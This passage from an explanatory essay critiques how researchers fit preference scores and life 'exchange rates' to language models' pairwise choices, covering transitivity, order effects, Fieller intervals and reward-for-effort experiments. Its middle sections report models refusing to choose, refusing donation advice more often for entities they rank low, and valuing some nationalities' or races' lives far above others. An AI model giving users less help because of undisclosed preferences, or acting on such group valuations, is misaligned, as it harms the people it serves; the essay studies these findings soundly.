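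The paper's results also suggest that a second explanation is needed. A single Bradley-Terry scale cannot violate strong transitivity. Yet Gemma 4 31B has a single scale for the Moral Machine items and its shortfall exceeds chance by 3.3 points, while OLMo 3 7B has a single scale for half-lives and its shortfall exceeds chance by 7.7 points. The highest count, 4.9 scales for DeepSeek-R1 14B, is close to the maximum of five, and in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four scales well but did worse with five.

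The factual questions show that a model whose choices fit several scales need not hold several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third by population on two of its scales and 41st on its main one. Different values can't explain that gap, and Chawla and colleagues attribute such cases to confusion about particular items. A model could be confused about a moral dilemma in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 were inconsistent even though they wrote out their reasoning before answering, so reasoning alone does not remove the inconsistencies, at least in models of this size.

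### Why Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles

Mazeika and colleagues drew random triads from 500 outcomes and found that cycles became rarer as language models became more capable, falling below 1% in the largest ones. They took this as evidence that the models have coherent preferences. Much of the apparent conflict with later studies arises because the studies counted different things.

Wasson and colleagues fail a set if any of its 35 triads is a cycle. If each triad had an independent 1% chance of being a cycle, 30% of sets would fail. The cycles they list make up 1.9% of all triads, and 0.5% for GPT-5.2, which would be well within the range of the chart by Mazeika and colleagues. Chawla and colleagues count shortfalls from strong transitivity, most of which need not be cycles. For example, if A is chosen over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time,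 this adds 15 points to their measure even though there is no cycle.

The items also differ. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Three outcomes drawn at random from this list are usually far apart, so almost any judge with an order will rank them consistently. Wasson and colleagues deliberately grouped acts of similar severity, and Chawla and colleagues compared one pedestrian with another. Cycles are more likely among such close items, as with the 30 patients in ten groups. Even if only 1% of triads were cyclic, the 500 outcomes would contain about 207,000 cycles among their 20.7 million triads, and the percentage doesn't show whether these are scattered or concentrated in one topic.

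Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles after averaging over both presentation orders. They defend averaging with examples such as GPT-4o's choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o consistently chose the car when the sum was $1,000 and the money when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it always picked option A, whether that was the car or the money. This does look like indifference, and averaging also improved held-out accuracy for a wide range of models. But averaging leaves many shares near 50%, and the number of cycles then depends on how the researcher treats near-ties. The appendix that Mazeika and colleagues cite for the procedure does not explain how near-ties were treated.

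Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. The largest model Chawla and colleagues tested has 35 billion parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues tested one with 405 billion, as well as GPT-4o. Gemma 4 31B, one of the largest models in the newer study, needed only one scale for three of the four tasks, which fits the trend Mazeika and colleagues report.

A cycle rate below 1% across varied outcomes is therefore good evidence that a model prefers some broad kinds of outcome to others, but weak evidence of how it orders two similar outcomes or of the exact distance between them. Researchers need that distance to turn scores into exchange rates, so they should measure the cycle count and held-out accuracy on the same narrow set of items that their claim covers.

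## Turning scores into exchange rates

An exchange rate is the quantity of one good that has the same value in a fitted model as a given quantity of another. For example, it might be the number of extra years an older patient would have to gain from a kidney to have the same claim to it as a younger one. Exchange rates avoid some of the weaknesses of latent scores, but they can become very large when judges' choices depend only weakly on quantities.

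### Dividing one coefficient by another

Suppose a kidney survey states how many years of life each patient would gain, and the fitted coefficients are −0.42 for being 70 instead of 30 and 0.08 for each year gained. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old then have equal scores when the 70-year-old would gain 0.42 / 0.08 = 5.25 more years.

The noise scale cancels in the ratio, so the rate would still be 5.25 years if the judges were twice as noisy. The rate also implies that, with either normal or logistic noise, judges should choose each patient half the time when the older patient gets 5.25 extra years.

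Economists estimate willingness to pay in this way, by dividing the coefficient of a feature, such as a shorter journey, by the coefficient of price. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same with tokens that an agent can keep or give up for an environmental benefit. A rate of two means the agent is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit.

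### What the survey has to vary

A ratio of coefficients describes a trade-off only if the survey varied both quantities. No respondent in the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues chose between different numbers of patients, so the ratio of two worths from that survey is not an exchange rate between patients.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to a sample of Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a baseline for the occupation, and in the main character's age at death, from 60 to 90. Chandra (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, had registered lifetime income and age at death as the two key randomizations for the human survey.

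The researchers inferred how much income a longer life was worth without asking respondents directly. They fitted a linear regression to 29,748 human choices, using the differences in log income, log age at death and other features, and then divided each coefficient by the one for log income. They note that careless answers do not affect these ratios, because if 20% of respondents chose at random, every coefficient would shrink by 20%.

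GPT-5.4's longevity coefficient was 1.84 times the human one, but its income coefficient was also larger, at 1.27 times the human one. Its valuation of longevity in terms of income was therefore only 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45 times the human valuation. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before choosing, the longevity and income coefficients were 2.02 and 0.89 times the human ones, and the relative valuation rose to 2.27, mostly because the income coefficient was smaller. The difference from the human valuation was statistically significant only with reasoning.

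The ratio also depends on how the researcher codes the quantities. The figure of 5.25 years assumes that every extra year adds the same amount to a patient's score. Suppose the survey only compared gains of 10 and 20 years, and their scores differed by 0.8. A logarithmic curve with a coefficient of 0.8 / ln 2 = 1.15 would fit equally well. Under that curve, the 70-year-old would need 4.4 extra years (14.4 in total) to match a 30-year-old who gains 10, and 8.8 extra years (28.8 in total) to match one who gains 20.

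Finally, the rate should stay within the range of quantities the survey covered. Abdel Haq and colleagues also valued whole stories in terms of income. If one story is worth 0.5 units of log income more than another, the difference is worth as much as multiplying income by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The highest income a story could show was twice the lowest, a difference of 0.69 in log income. A valuation above 0.69 would therefore assume that the logarithmic relationship also holds for larger income changes than the survey tested within any story.

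### Intervals for a ratio

The usual standard error for a ratio r = g/h comes from the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimates:

standard error of r = √[ Var(g) + r² Var(h) − 2r Cov(g, h) ] / |h|

This works well when h is many times its own standard error. When h could be close to zero, Fieller's method is safer. It keeps every value of r that the data do not reject, meaning every r for which

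(g − rh)² ≤ 1.96² × [ Var(g) + r² Var(h) − 2r Cov(g, h) ]

The table applies both methods to the rate of 5.25 years. The age coefficient has a standard error of 0.10, and its error is independent of the error in the life-year coefficient.

| Standard error of the life-year coefficient (0.08) | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 to 8.0 | 2.7 to 8.5 |
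| 0.03 | 0.7 to 9.8 | 2.3 to 20.6 |
| 0.05 | −1.6 to 12.1 | above 1.9 or below −22.9 |

In the bottom row, the life-year coefficient is not significantly different from zero. Judges may care so little about extra years that even a huge number of years would not make up for the patient's age. Fieller's interval therefore has no upper limit. The delta method gives an upper limit of about 12 years, which the data do not support.

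Researchers can also calculate the ratio in each of many bootstrap samples or Bayesian draws. *Jointly Modeling Preferences* does this and reports the median because the rates are unbounded and skewed, so an average could depend mostly on a few draws with tiny denominators. Abdel Haq and colleagues used the delta method, which is reasonable for their data because the human income coefficient is about seven times its standard error.

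### How Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues used fitted scores to estimate how language models trade off human lives. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write outcomes of the form "N units of X" for several goods and quantities, such as different numbers of people from each country being saved.
2. Ask the model to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fit a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own score.
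3. For each good, fit the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the scores. Drop the good if the mean squared error exceeds 0.05.
4. Find the quantities at which the curves for two goods give equal scores.

N(X) units of X equal N(Y) units of Y when

a(X) ln N(X) + b(X) = a(Y) ln N(Y) + b(Y)

If both curves have the same slope a, and the intercept for Y is higher by d, this simplifies to

N(X) / N(Y) = e^(d/a)

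The exponent d/a is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, so the noise scale cancels here too. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences determine a utility function only up to order-preserving transformations. An exact point of indifference stays the same under any such transformation, so in principle the method relies on weaker assumptions about the scores than a claim about the size of a gap does.

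If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity. Suppose X has a slope of 0.3, Y has a slope of 0.6, and Y's intercept is higher by 0.7. One unit of Y then equals about 10 units of X, but one unit of X equals 0.31 units of Y, which implies a rate of only 3.2 to 1. At 100 units of Y, the rate is about 1,000 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues say they combine forward and backward comparisons to obtain reciprocal rates, but they give no formula. A geometric mean of the first two rates would give about 5.7 to 1, which is far below the rate at 100 units of Y.

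Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o treated about 10 lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan, and about 10 Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It also valued lives in China above those in the United States, and lives in Pakistan above both. In a separate comparison of wellbeing, it valued its own above that of a middle-class American. They call these biases morally concerning and say that the model's answers to direct questions might contradict them.

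### Weak sensitivity to numbers

A large exchange rate can result from a strong preference between groups or from a weak response to the number of people saved. Suppose two judges have an intercept gap of 0.7 in favour of Japanese over American lives. One has a slope of 1, which gives a rate of 2 to 1, and the other has a slope of 0.3, which gives about 10 to 1. The table shows how often each judge would save one Japanese person rather than a group of Americans, calculated from the logistic curve.

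| Americans in the other group | Slope 1 | Slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 62% |
| 10 | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 2% | 34% |

The judges are equally likely to favour the Japanese person when each group contains one person. The second judge has the higher exchange rate because the number of lives has less effect on that judge's choices. Given a choice between saving ten Americans and saving one, this judge would save the ten only 67% of the time. A rate of 10 to 1 therefore means that nationality affects the choice about as much as a tenfold difference in numbers, and for this judge both effects are small.

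The size of the rate is very sensitive to both the gap and the slope:

| Intercept gap | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10 | 1,100 |

Small errors in the fit also change the exchange rate more when the slope is shallow. Suppose the gap of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.10, the slope has a standard error of 0.05, and the two estimates' errors are independent. Fieller's method then gives a 95% interval for the rate of 1.6 to 2.5 when the slope is 1, and 4.5 to 41 when the slope is 0.3.

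This problem remains even when the logarithmic curve fits closely. Mazeika and colleagues' cut-off allows a typical error of √0.05 ≈ 0.22 in the score of a single outcome. An error of that size changes the number of lives needed to match the score by a factor of 1.25 at a slope of 1, and by a factor of 2.1 at a slope of 0.3. Fitting the curve to several quantities averages out only the part of the error that varies from one quantity to the next.

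Mazeika and colleagues found that their scores correlated highly across languages, wordings and option labels. But exchange rates can change a lot even when scores correlate highly across many outcomes. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.97 between two wordings, the gap between two outcomes typically changes by about 0.35. If the slope is 0.3, a change of that size in the gap between two countries' curves would multiply or divide the exchange rate by 3.2. Researchers who report exchange rates should therefore also report the slopes and test how much the rates vary between wordings.

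### The dispute over the headline result

Critics objected that "willing to trade off" 10 lives for one suggests more than the method shows. The researchers asked for preferences between hypothetical outcomes, fitted one model to the answers and another to the resulting scores, and calculated where two curves met. They did not test whether GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, or give Japanese lives ten times the weight when comparing charities, though a reader might expect either from the phrase. The survey covered only some pairs, so GPT-4o may never have had to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life. If it did, its answer need not match the fitted curves.

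The paper's first author replied that the logarithmic curves fit very well and that the researchers had excluded the cases where they did not, so this step loses little information. That is a good answer to the concern that the curve misrepresents the scores, but it does not show that a direct choice would agree with the headline, or that GPT-4o responds strongly to the number of lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses outcomes of the same kind to test a separate question, whether fitted scores predict behaviour.

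One critic reran the experiment and argued that the prompt was ambiguous. It presented the options as observations about the state of the world and asked which implied state the model would prefer. One option might say that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. The prompt did not say that choosing one group meant the other would die. The critic added this information, so that each option listed both the people saved and the people who died. The exchange rates for GPT-4o became much smaller:

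| Lives treated as equal | Original wording, rerun | With deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the American and Christian rates fell by a factor of about four. Because each rate depends on d/a, we can't tell from the rates alone whether the new wording reduced the gap between groups or made GPT-4o more responsive to numbers. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave rates of about 6 to 1, compared with about 10 to 1 in the paper.

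The critic suggested that GPT-4o might have been judging which piece of news was better. News that an American has recovered from malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and might point to an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer to hear that a Nigerian had recovered without valuing Nigerian lives more. The first author replied that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so the news would have few wider implications. He also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the prompt had hardly changed the results.

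But he agreed that the researchers should have been clearer about whether the options were mutually exclusive, and said that the model does not have a single utility function. He also reported that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. There may still be a real bias in quick answers to this kind of question, but the figure of 10 to 1 applies to one wording without reasoning, so it cannot be taken as the value GPT-4o places on American lives in general.

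*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the national differences by letting GPT-4o choose "neutral". The model's answers then consistently indicated that it valued lives equally regardless of nationality. But a judge may lean one way and still prefer not to act on it, as McElfresh and colleagues found when they let people leave a kidney decision to a coin flip. A stronger test would also vary the numbers. A model that values all lives equally should answer "neutral" when comparing one American with one Japanese person, but choose ten Americans over one Japanese person. If it answered "neutral" in both cases, it would be avoiding the comparison.

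### Newer models

In October 2025, an independent replication applied much the same method to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated about 18 white lives as equal to one South Asian life and about 8 as equal to one Black life. OpenAI's GPT-5 treated non-white groups almost equally, but it treated about 20 white lives as equal to one non-white life. Of the models tested, only xAI's Grok 4 Fast had roughly equal rates across race and sex. Large rates therefore appear in some models besides GPT-4o, but not in all.

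The exchange rates can depend heavily on what a group is called. GPT-5 valued most categories of immigrant, including "undocumented immigrants", at roughly 33 times the value of an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. But it valued "illegal aliens" at only about three times an ICE agent. The two terms refer largely to the same people, yet the figures imply an exchange rate of about 11 to 1 between them. The model seems to be responding partly to the tone of the label, which makes it harder to interpret the rates between groups that really are different.

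Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most extreme exchange rate, at about 7,000 ICE agents to one undocumented immigrant. At a slope of 1, this rate would require a score gap of 8.9. The scores that Mazeika and colleagues fitted run from about −3 to 3, so on a similar scale the slope could be no higher than about 0.7. Unless the survey compared groups whose sizes differed by a factor of thousands, the rate comes from extending the fitted curves far beyond the data.

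The order of the groups survived the rewording, but later work casts doubt on it too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries. An exchange rate between nationalities should therefore be reported with the deployment context as well as the wording.

### Asking people about the trade-off itself

A researcher can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking judges to make the trade-off directly and varying the quantities until they change their answer. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) did this in *For Shorter or Poorer* with 20,000 people in seven countries, including India, Nigeria and the United States. They asked people whether they would buy a drug that would prolong their life but leave their household in poverty for the rest of their life. In another version, the drug would halve the household's income. The questions varied how long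 the respondent would live without the drug and how many years it would add.

The aim was to estimate θ, the share of a year's value that a person loses by spending that year in poverty. Suppose someone has T years left without the drug and would gain G more with it. If all years count equally apart from poverty, the drug is worth buying when

(T + G)(1 − θ) > T, or θ < G / (T + G)

Someone who refuses the drug when it would extend 10 remaining years to 20 therefore has a θ above 0.5. If the same person accepts it when it would extend 5 years to 20, their θ is below 0.75. For this person, losing one year of life is as bad as living in poverty for somewhere between 1.33 and 2 years. These limits come from two choices, without a noise curve or a fitted slope.

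Decerf and colleagues estimate that θ lies between 0.5 and 1, so losing one year of life is as bad as spending one to two years in poverty. Their main estimate is 0.75, or 1.33 years in poverty. The one-year lower bound is partly an assumption, because they rule out a year in poverty being worse than a lost year of life. The survey answers are hypothetical, and a person who says they would refuse the drug might take it when dying.

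Still, the estimate was fairly stable across countries. It also changed little when the researchers described the choice from a third person's perspective, showed pictures of the lower standard of living, or excluded people who failed a transitivity check. For GPT-4o, in contrast, stating that the other group would die cut the American exchange rate from 6.2 to 1.7.

Researchers could likewise ask a language model to choose between saving one Japanese person and saving 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 Americans, tell it who would die in each case, and find the number at which its choices split evenly. If the exchange rate is 10 to 1, the model should usually save one Japanese person over five Americans, and one set of direct questions could test this.

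Different question formats may still give different rates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a language model's answers to different types of question about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms could all come from one set of dollar values, and concluded that the answers were not self-consistent. The paper adds that consistent answers would not prove the dollar values accurate, because they could still misrepresent the preferences of the person the model is supposed to describe.

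## Whether fitted scores measure what the judge values

A statistical model can predict a judge's choices very well without measuring the judge's values. If a judge always picked the patient with the longer description, the patients' scores would depend on description length and would predict the next choice almost perfectly. Real judges are less simple, but question layout, changes of mood and answering habits can also produce regular patterns in their choices.

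### Order effects in forced choices

Suppose a language model choosing between two outcomes, x and y, picks x every time when x comes first but only 40% of the time when x comes second. The table compares this model with two other judges.

| Judge | Picks x when x comes first | Picks x when x comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-sensitive | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 70% |
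| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Averaged over both orders, x scores 0.85 higher than y for each of the first two judges. But only the steady judge favours x in both orders. The position-sensitive judge picks y 60% of the time when y comes first.

Whether the average misrepresents this judge depends on why position matters. The judge may prefer x on 40% of occasions and have no preference on the rest, when it picks whichever option comes first. If it chose at random on those occasions instead, it would pick x 70% of the time in both orders, just like the steady judge, so the average would be a fair summary. But the first position may give an option a constant boost that competes with a real preference for x, in which case the average understates that preference. If the judge picked x 99% of the time when x came first, rather than 100%, a regression with a position term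 would put x ahead of y by 2.1. At 99.9%, the lead would be 3.3.

Mazeika and colleagues favour the first explanation. When models had no consistent favourite in a pair, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", as would be expected if each model used that letter to mean "no preference". Order effects also became rarer in larger models. In an online discussion, a critic argued that order sometimes affects the answer more than the model's preferences do, so the preferences must be weak at best and may be outweighed by habits such as favouring one letter. A defender of the paper replied that a Thurstone model already allows for random influences on a choice, and that order is one of them.

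Showing each pair in both orders stops position from favouring any particular outcome. But unlike ordinary noise, the effect of position is predictable: anyone who knows the order can tell which way it will push the answer. Averaging the two orders made the fitted scores better at predicting hidden choices, but it would have done so under either explanation, because averaging also removes a constant boost.

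Small changes to the options would be a better test. A judge who prefers more money to less can be exactly indifferent between a car and a sum of money at only one sum. GPT-4o always answered "A" at $3,000. If it also did so at $2,500 and $3,500, indifference could not explain all three results. Either position would be outweighing a weak preference, or the model would have no settled way to compare a car with money. The range of sums over which it always answered "A" would also show how weak the preference is. One critic suggested a similar measure for all outcomes, an exchange rate between the favoured position and other goods, but doubted it was a good idea and found the indifference explanation reasonable.

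### Refusals and opt-outs

Forcing a choice can also make a refusal look like a preference. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two entities a user should donate to. The models often refused, for example because the choice was personal or because they had to stay neutral. To get answers, the researchers either told the model to begin with a statement of compliance or wrote one at the start of its reply, and they repeated a question up to 100 times. In a separate run without these statements, one model gave no usable answer to 37% of the questions, even after 100 attempts. Scores fitted only to the answers eventually obtained do not reflect that the model mostly declined to choose.

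Ordinary pairwise scores have no natural zero, so they can't show whether a language model would rather do a task than opt out. The online post *do llms have stable preferences* fitted a Bradley-Terry model to language models' choices between tasks, with an opt-out option whose score was set to 0. A positive score then means that the model would usually rather do the task than opt out. In a moral survey, though, an opt-out would partly measure how willing people are to decide, as the coin flip did for McElfresh and colleagues.

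### People who change their answers

Human judges also give different answers to the same question. In the larger of two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues asked 82 people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed the answers of the 52 people who gave at least 300. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the feature order shuffled. People departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on the three easy pairs and 12–14% of the time on the three controversial ones. (The abstract gives a range of 10–18% across both studies, but the rates for individual pairs in the smaller study were 5–10%.) Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

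These rates indicate more inconsistency than they seem to. A person's "usual" answer is the one they gave more often, so even someone who chose by coin flip all 20 times would depart from it only about 41% of the time on average.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. After each choice, participants had to confirm it or go back and change it, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. They also took longer to give unusual answers. On one pair, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

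People changed their answers most when their fitted scores for the two patients were close, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Boerstler and colleagues fitted those scores to all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones, so the fitting itself produces part of this relationship. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this by leaving the repeated pairs out of the fit, and found the same relationship among 404 people who completed at least three sessions. These people departed from their usual answers 6–20% of the time on average, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

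Fitted scores are harder to interpret when the way a person decides changes. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. The comparison is rough because the models of different people used the answers from all their sessions. The researchers also simulated participants who followed a fixed list of rules without error, and their session models agreed on 89% of pairs. The small number of questions in each session would therefore seem to explain about 11 points of the 17% disagreement between models of the same real person, leaving about 6 points that it doesn't explain.

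Keswani and colleagues found that some participants took fewer features into account as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction. They argue that researchers should respect a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. A pooled score doesn't show which kind of change occurred. Suppose a judge's coefficient for heavy drinking is −2 in the first week of sessions and 0 in the second. For pairs of patients who differ only in drinking, the pooled answers give a coefficient of about −0.8. Pooling is sensible if the change was noise, but if the judge really decided that drinking is irrelevant, −0.8 doesn't match their view in either week.

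Asking for reasons can help, but it may also change the answer. In the earlier interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 4 of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why they cared or didn't care about a patient's dependents. Another four wanted more information and said it might change their initial judgement. Some people may therefore work out what they value while answering, so a survey that never asks for reasons could record a view they would soon have abandoned. A coin-flip option would let them express doubt, but it wouldn't show what they would choose after more thought.

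### Rewards for better work

If a judge values an outcome, we might expect this to show in more than its questionnaire answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answers matched the fitted scores. The paper's first author defended treating these answers as actions, arguing that what a language model says is effectively what it does. A critic objected that no painting was in danger and that the models could tell. The author replied that researchers can study an AI's decisions without the AI believing the scenario is real.

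*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, reports an experiment in which language models could act on their preferences by doing better work. The researchers first fitted Thurstone scores to seven models' choices between outcomes. Some outcomes were policies, and others involved saving some number of animals or of people from different countries and religions. On average, the scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

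Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

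| Change to the prompt | How often the panel preferred the resulting text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked reward instead of low-ranked reward | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort added | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful reward instead of no reward | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The appeal for effort had an effect of 1.20 in log-odds, while the upper end of the interval for a high-ranked reward is 0.14. Rewards may therefore have a small effect, but at most about an eighth as large. A wider gap between the two rewards' scores did not produce a bigger difference in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better texts than a competition with no stated reward.

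Ackerman writes in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the work, that a strong appeal for effort had not improved the models' results on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers looked for writing tasks where it did. The figure of 76.8% therefore doesn't show how much such appeals help in general. But the researchers had to select tasks this way, because a reward can't improve work that is already the best a model can do.

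### Is reward for effort a fair test?

Ackerman argues that people show they value one thing over another by working harder for it. This is often true when people choose how hard to work. But a translator may care far more about one client's cause than another's and still translate equally well for both, because that is what a good translator does. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful could similarly hide their preferences.

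The appeal for effort also had an advantage over the reward because it was an instruction, and developers train language models to follow instructions. A model offered a reward had to infer that it should try harder. The example prompt in Ackerman's post also includes the instruction to "focus solely on the essay topic", which might discourage the model from considering the reward.

Some readers of the post suspected that the models knew the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful rewards did affect the writing, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion. The first point is only partly convincing, because developers train models to avoid helping with things like bioweapons, and a model might write a worse essay when a prompt mentions them whether or not it believes the sponsor exists. Another reader asked how people would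 behave in the same experiment. Ackerman agreed that a human comparison would be useful but said the project couldn't afford one. Without it, we don't know how much better people would write for a cause they preferred.

The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a model will work harder for an outcome with a high score. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't value the outcome at all, since preferences can affect behaviour in other ways.

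### Advice, refusals and games

Slama and colleagues found much closer agreement when the behaviour resembled the original questions. They showed their five models pairs drawn from 72 entities and asked which one they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. They turned each set of choices into Elo ratings, which use the same logistic curve as the Bradley-Terry model, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When a user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the models also gave more to the ones they preferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. The models refused to give donation advice more often when a question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

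"Which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, which makes the first result less surprising. A model that judges one charity to do more good could choose it both times without wanting anything for itself. The prompt also said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own opinions. The refusals are more interesting, because nobody had asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Someone asking for advice could get less help because of a model's preference that they don't know about.

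Slama and colleagues found that a model's preference for an entity had only small and inconsistent effects on the quality of its work. They told the models that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a particular entity. Two models scored higher when they preferred the entity, by less than one percentage point, but one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. The researchers detected no effect on longer tasks that involved using tools or solving computer-security puzzles, but they tested only ten entities per model on those tasks and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

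In economic games too, estimated preferences depend on the type of behaviour used to fit them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found that models appeared to care more about the environment and their partner's payoff when their preferences were estimated from one-off choices than when they were estimated from strategic games.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such mismatches. They point out that earlier studies tried to predict language models' behaviour from broad personality traits, which only weakly predict specific behaviour even in people. Questions about a specific intended action predict human behaviour much better. By the same reasoning, a ranking of whose lives a model would save may not predict well how good its writing about bike lanes is. To learn what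 advice a model will give about kidneys, a researcher should test the scores on kidney advice.

### From being chosen to being worth more

A score that passed all these tests might still not measure moral value. Whether it does depends partly on what the judge was asked. Freedman and colleagues told participants to imagine that they were responsible for a kidney and to select the patient they believed should receive it, which calls for a moral judgement. Mazeika and colleagues asked language models which state of the world they would prefer, a question a judge could answer without considering what is right.

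A judge who says that one patient should get a kidney doesn't necessarily think that this patient's life is worth more. Both repeated-session studies included each patient's years on the waiting list. Someone who chooses a patient who has waited seven years over one who has waited three may think it is her turn. Another judge may favour a patient with two children for the children's sake. The fitted model adds fairness, benefits to other people and benefits to the patient together into one number. It would be more accurate to call this number a priority score for kidneys than a measure of a patient's worth.

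There is still a case for treating such judgements as moral evidence. We cannot measure moral value directly, and people often reject a moral theory because it conflicts with their judgement about a particular case. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against "considered judgments". He excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Participants in a kidney survey at least have no personal stake in which imaginary patient gets the kidney.

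Rawls's conditions, however, would keep the easy pairs, on which people almost always gave the same answer, and exclude many of the controversial ones. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the distances between patients only if some answers are inconsistent. The judgements with the best claim to moral authority would therefore show which patient should come first, but little about how far apart the patients are.

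Collecting more judgements helps only if the judges are reliable. Suppose 101 people vote independently on which of two patients has the better claim, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The fitted scores would have equally small standard errors in both cases, so the statistical output would not show which case applied.

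Ackerman reports that the models in the reward experiment valued people from sub-Saharan African countries much more highly than people from Western Europe. We treat this result as a fact about the models and look for its cause in their training, and hardly anyone would conclude from it that African lives are worth more. Someone who treats human scores as moral evidence has to explain why human choices deserve more trust, when upbringing and prejudice shape those choices too.

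One reply is that people can give reasons, notice when a reason is bad and change their minds, as some of the kidney participants did in their interviews. This is a good reason to give more weight to choices that survive reflection, but the score doesn't show which choices did.

The same issue arises when researchers try to correct a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model simulated six Americans, using ages, occupations and other characteristics from census data. Training on these votes can make a model choose more like the assembly, and the researchers report that it reduced political bias. But the votes were a language model's predictions of how people would answer. Even with real citizens, a close match would show only that the training had worked.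 The new scores would be morally better only if the citizens had judged well.
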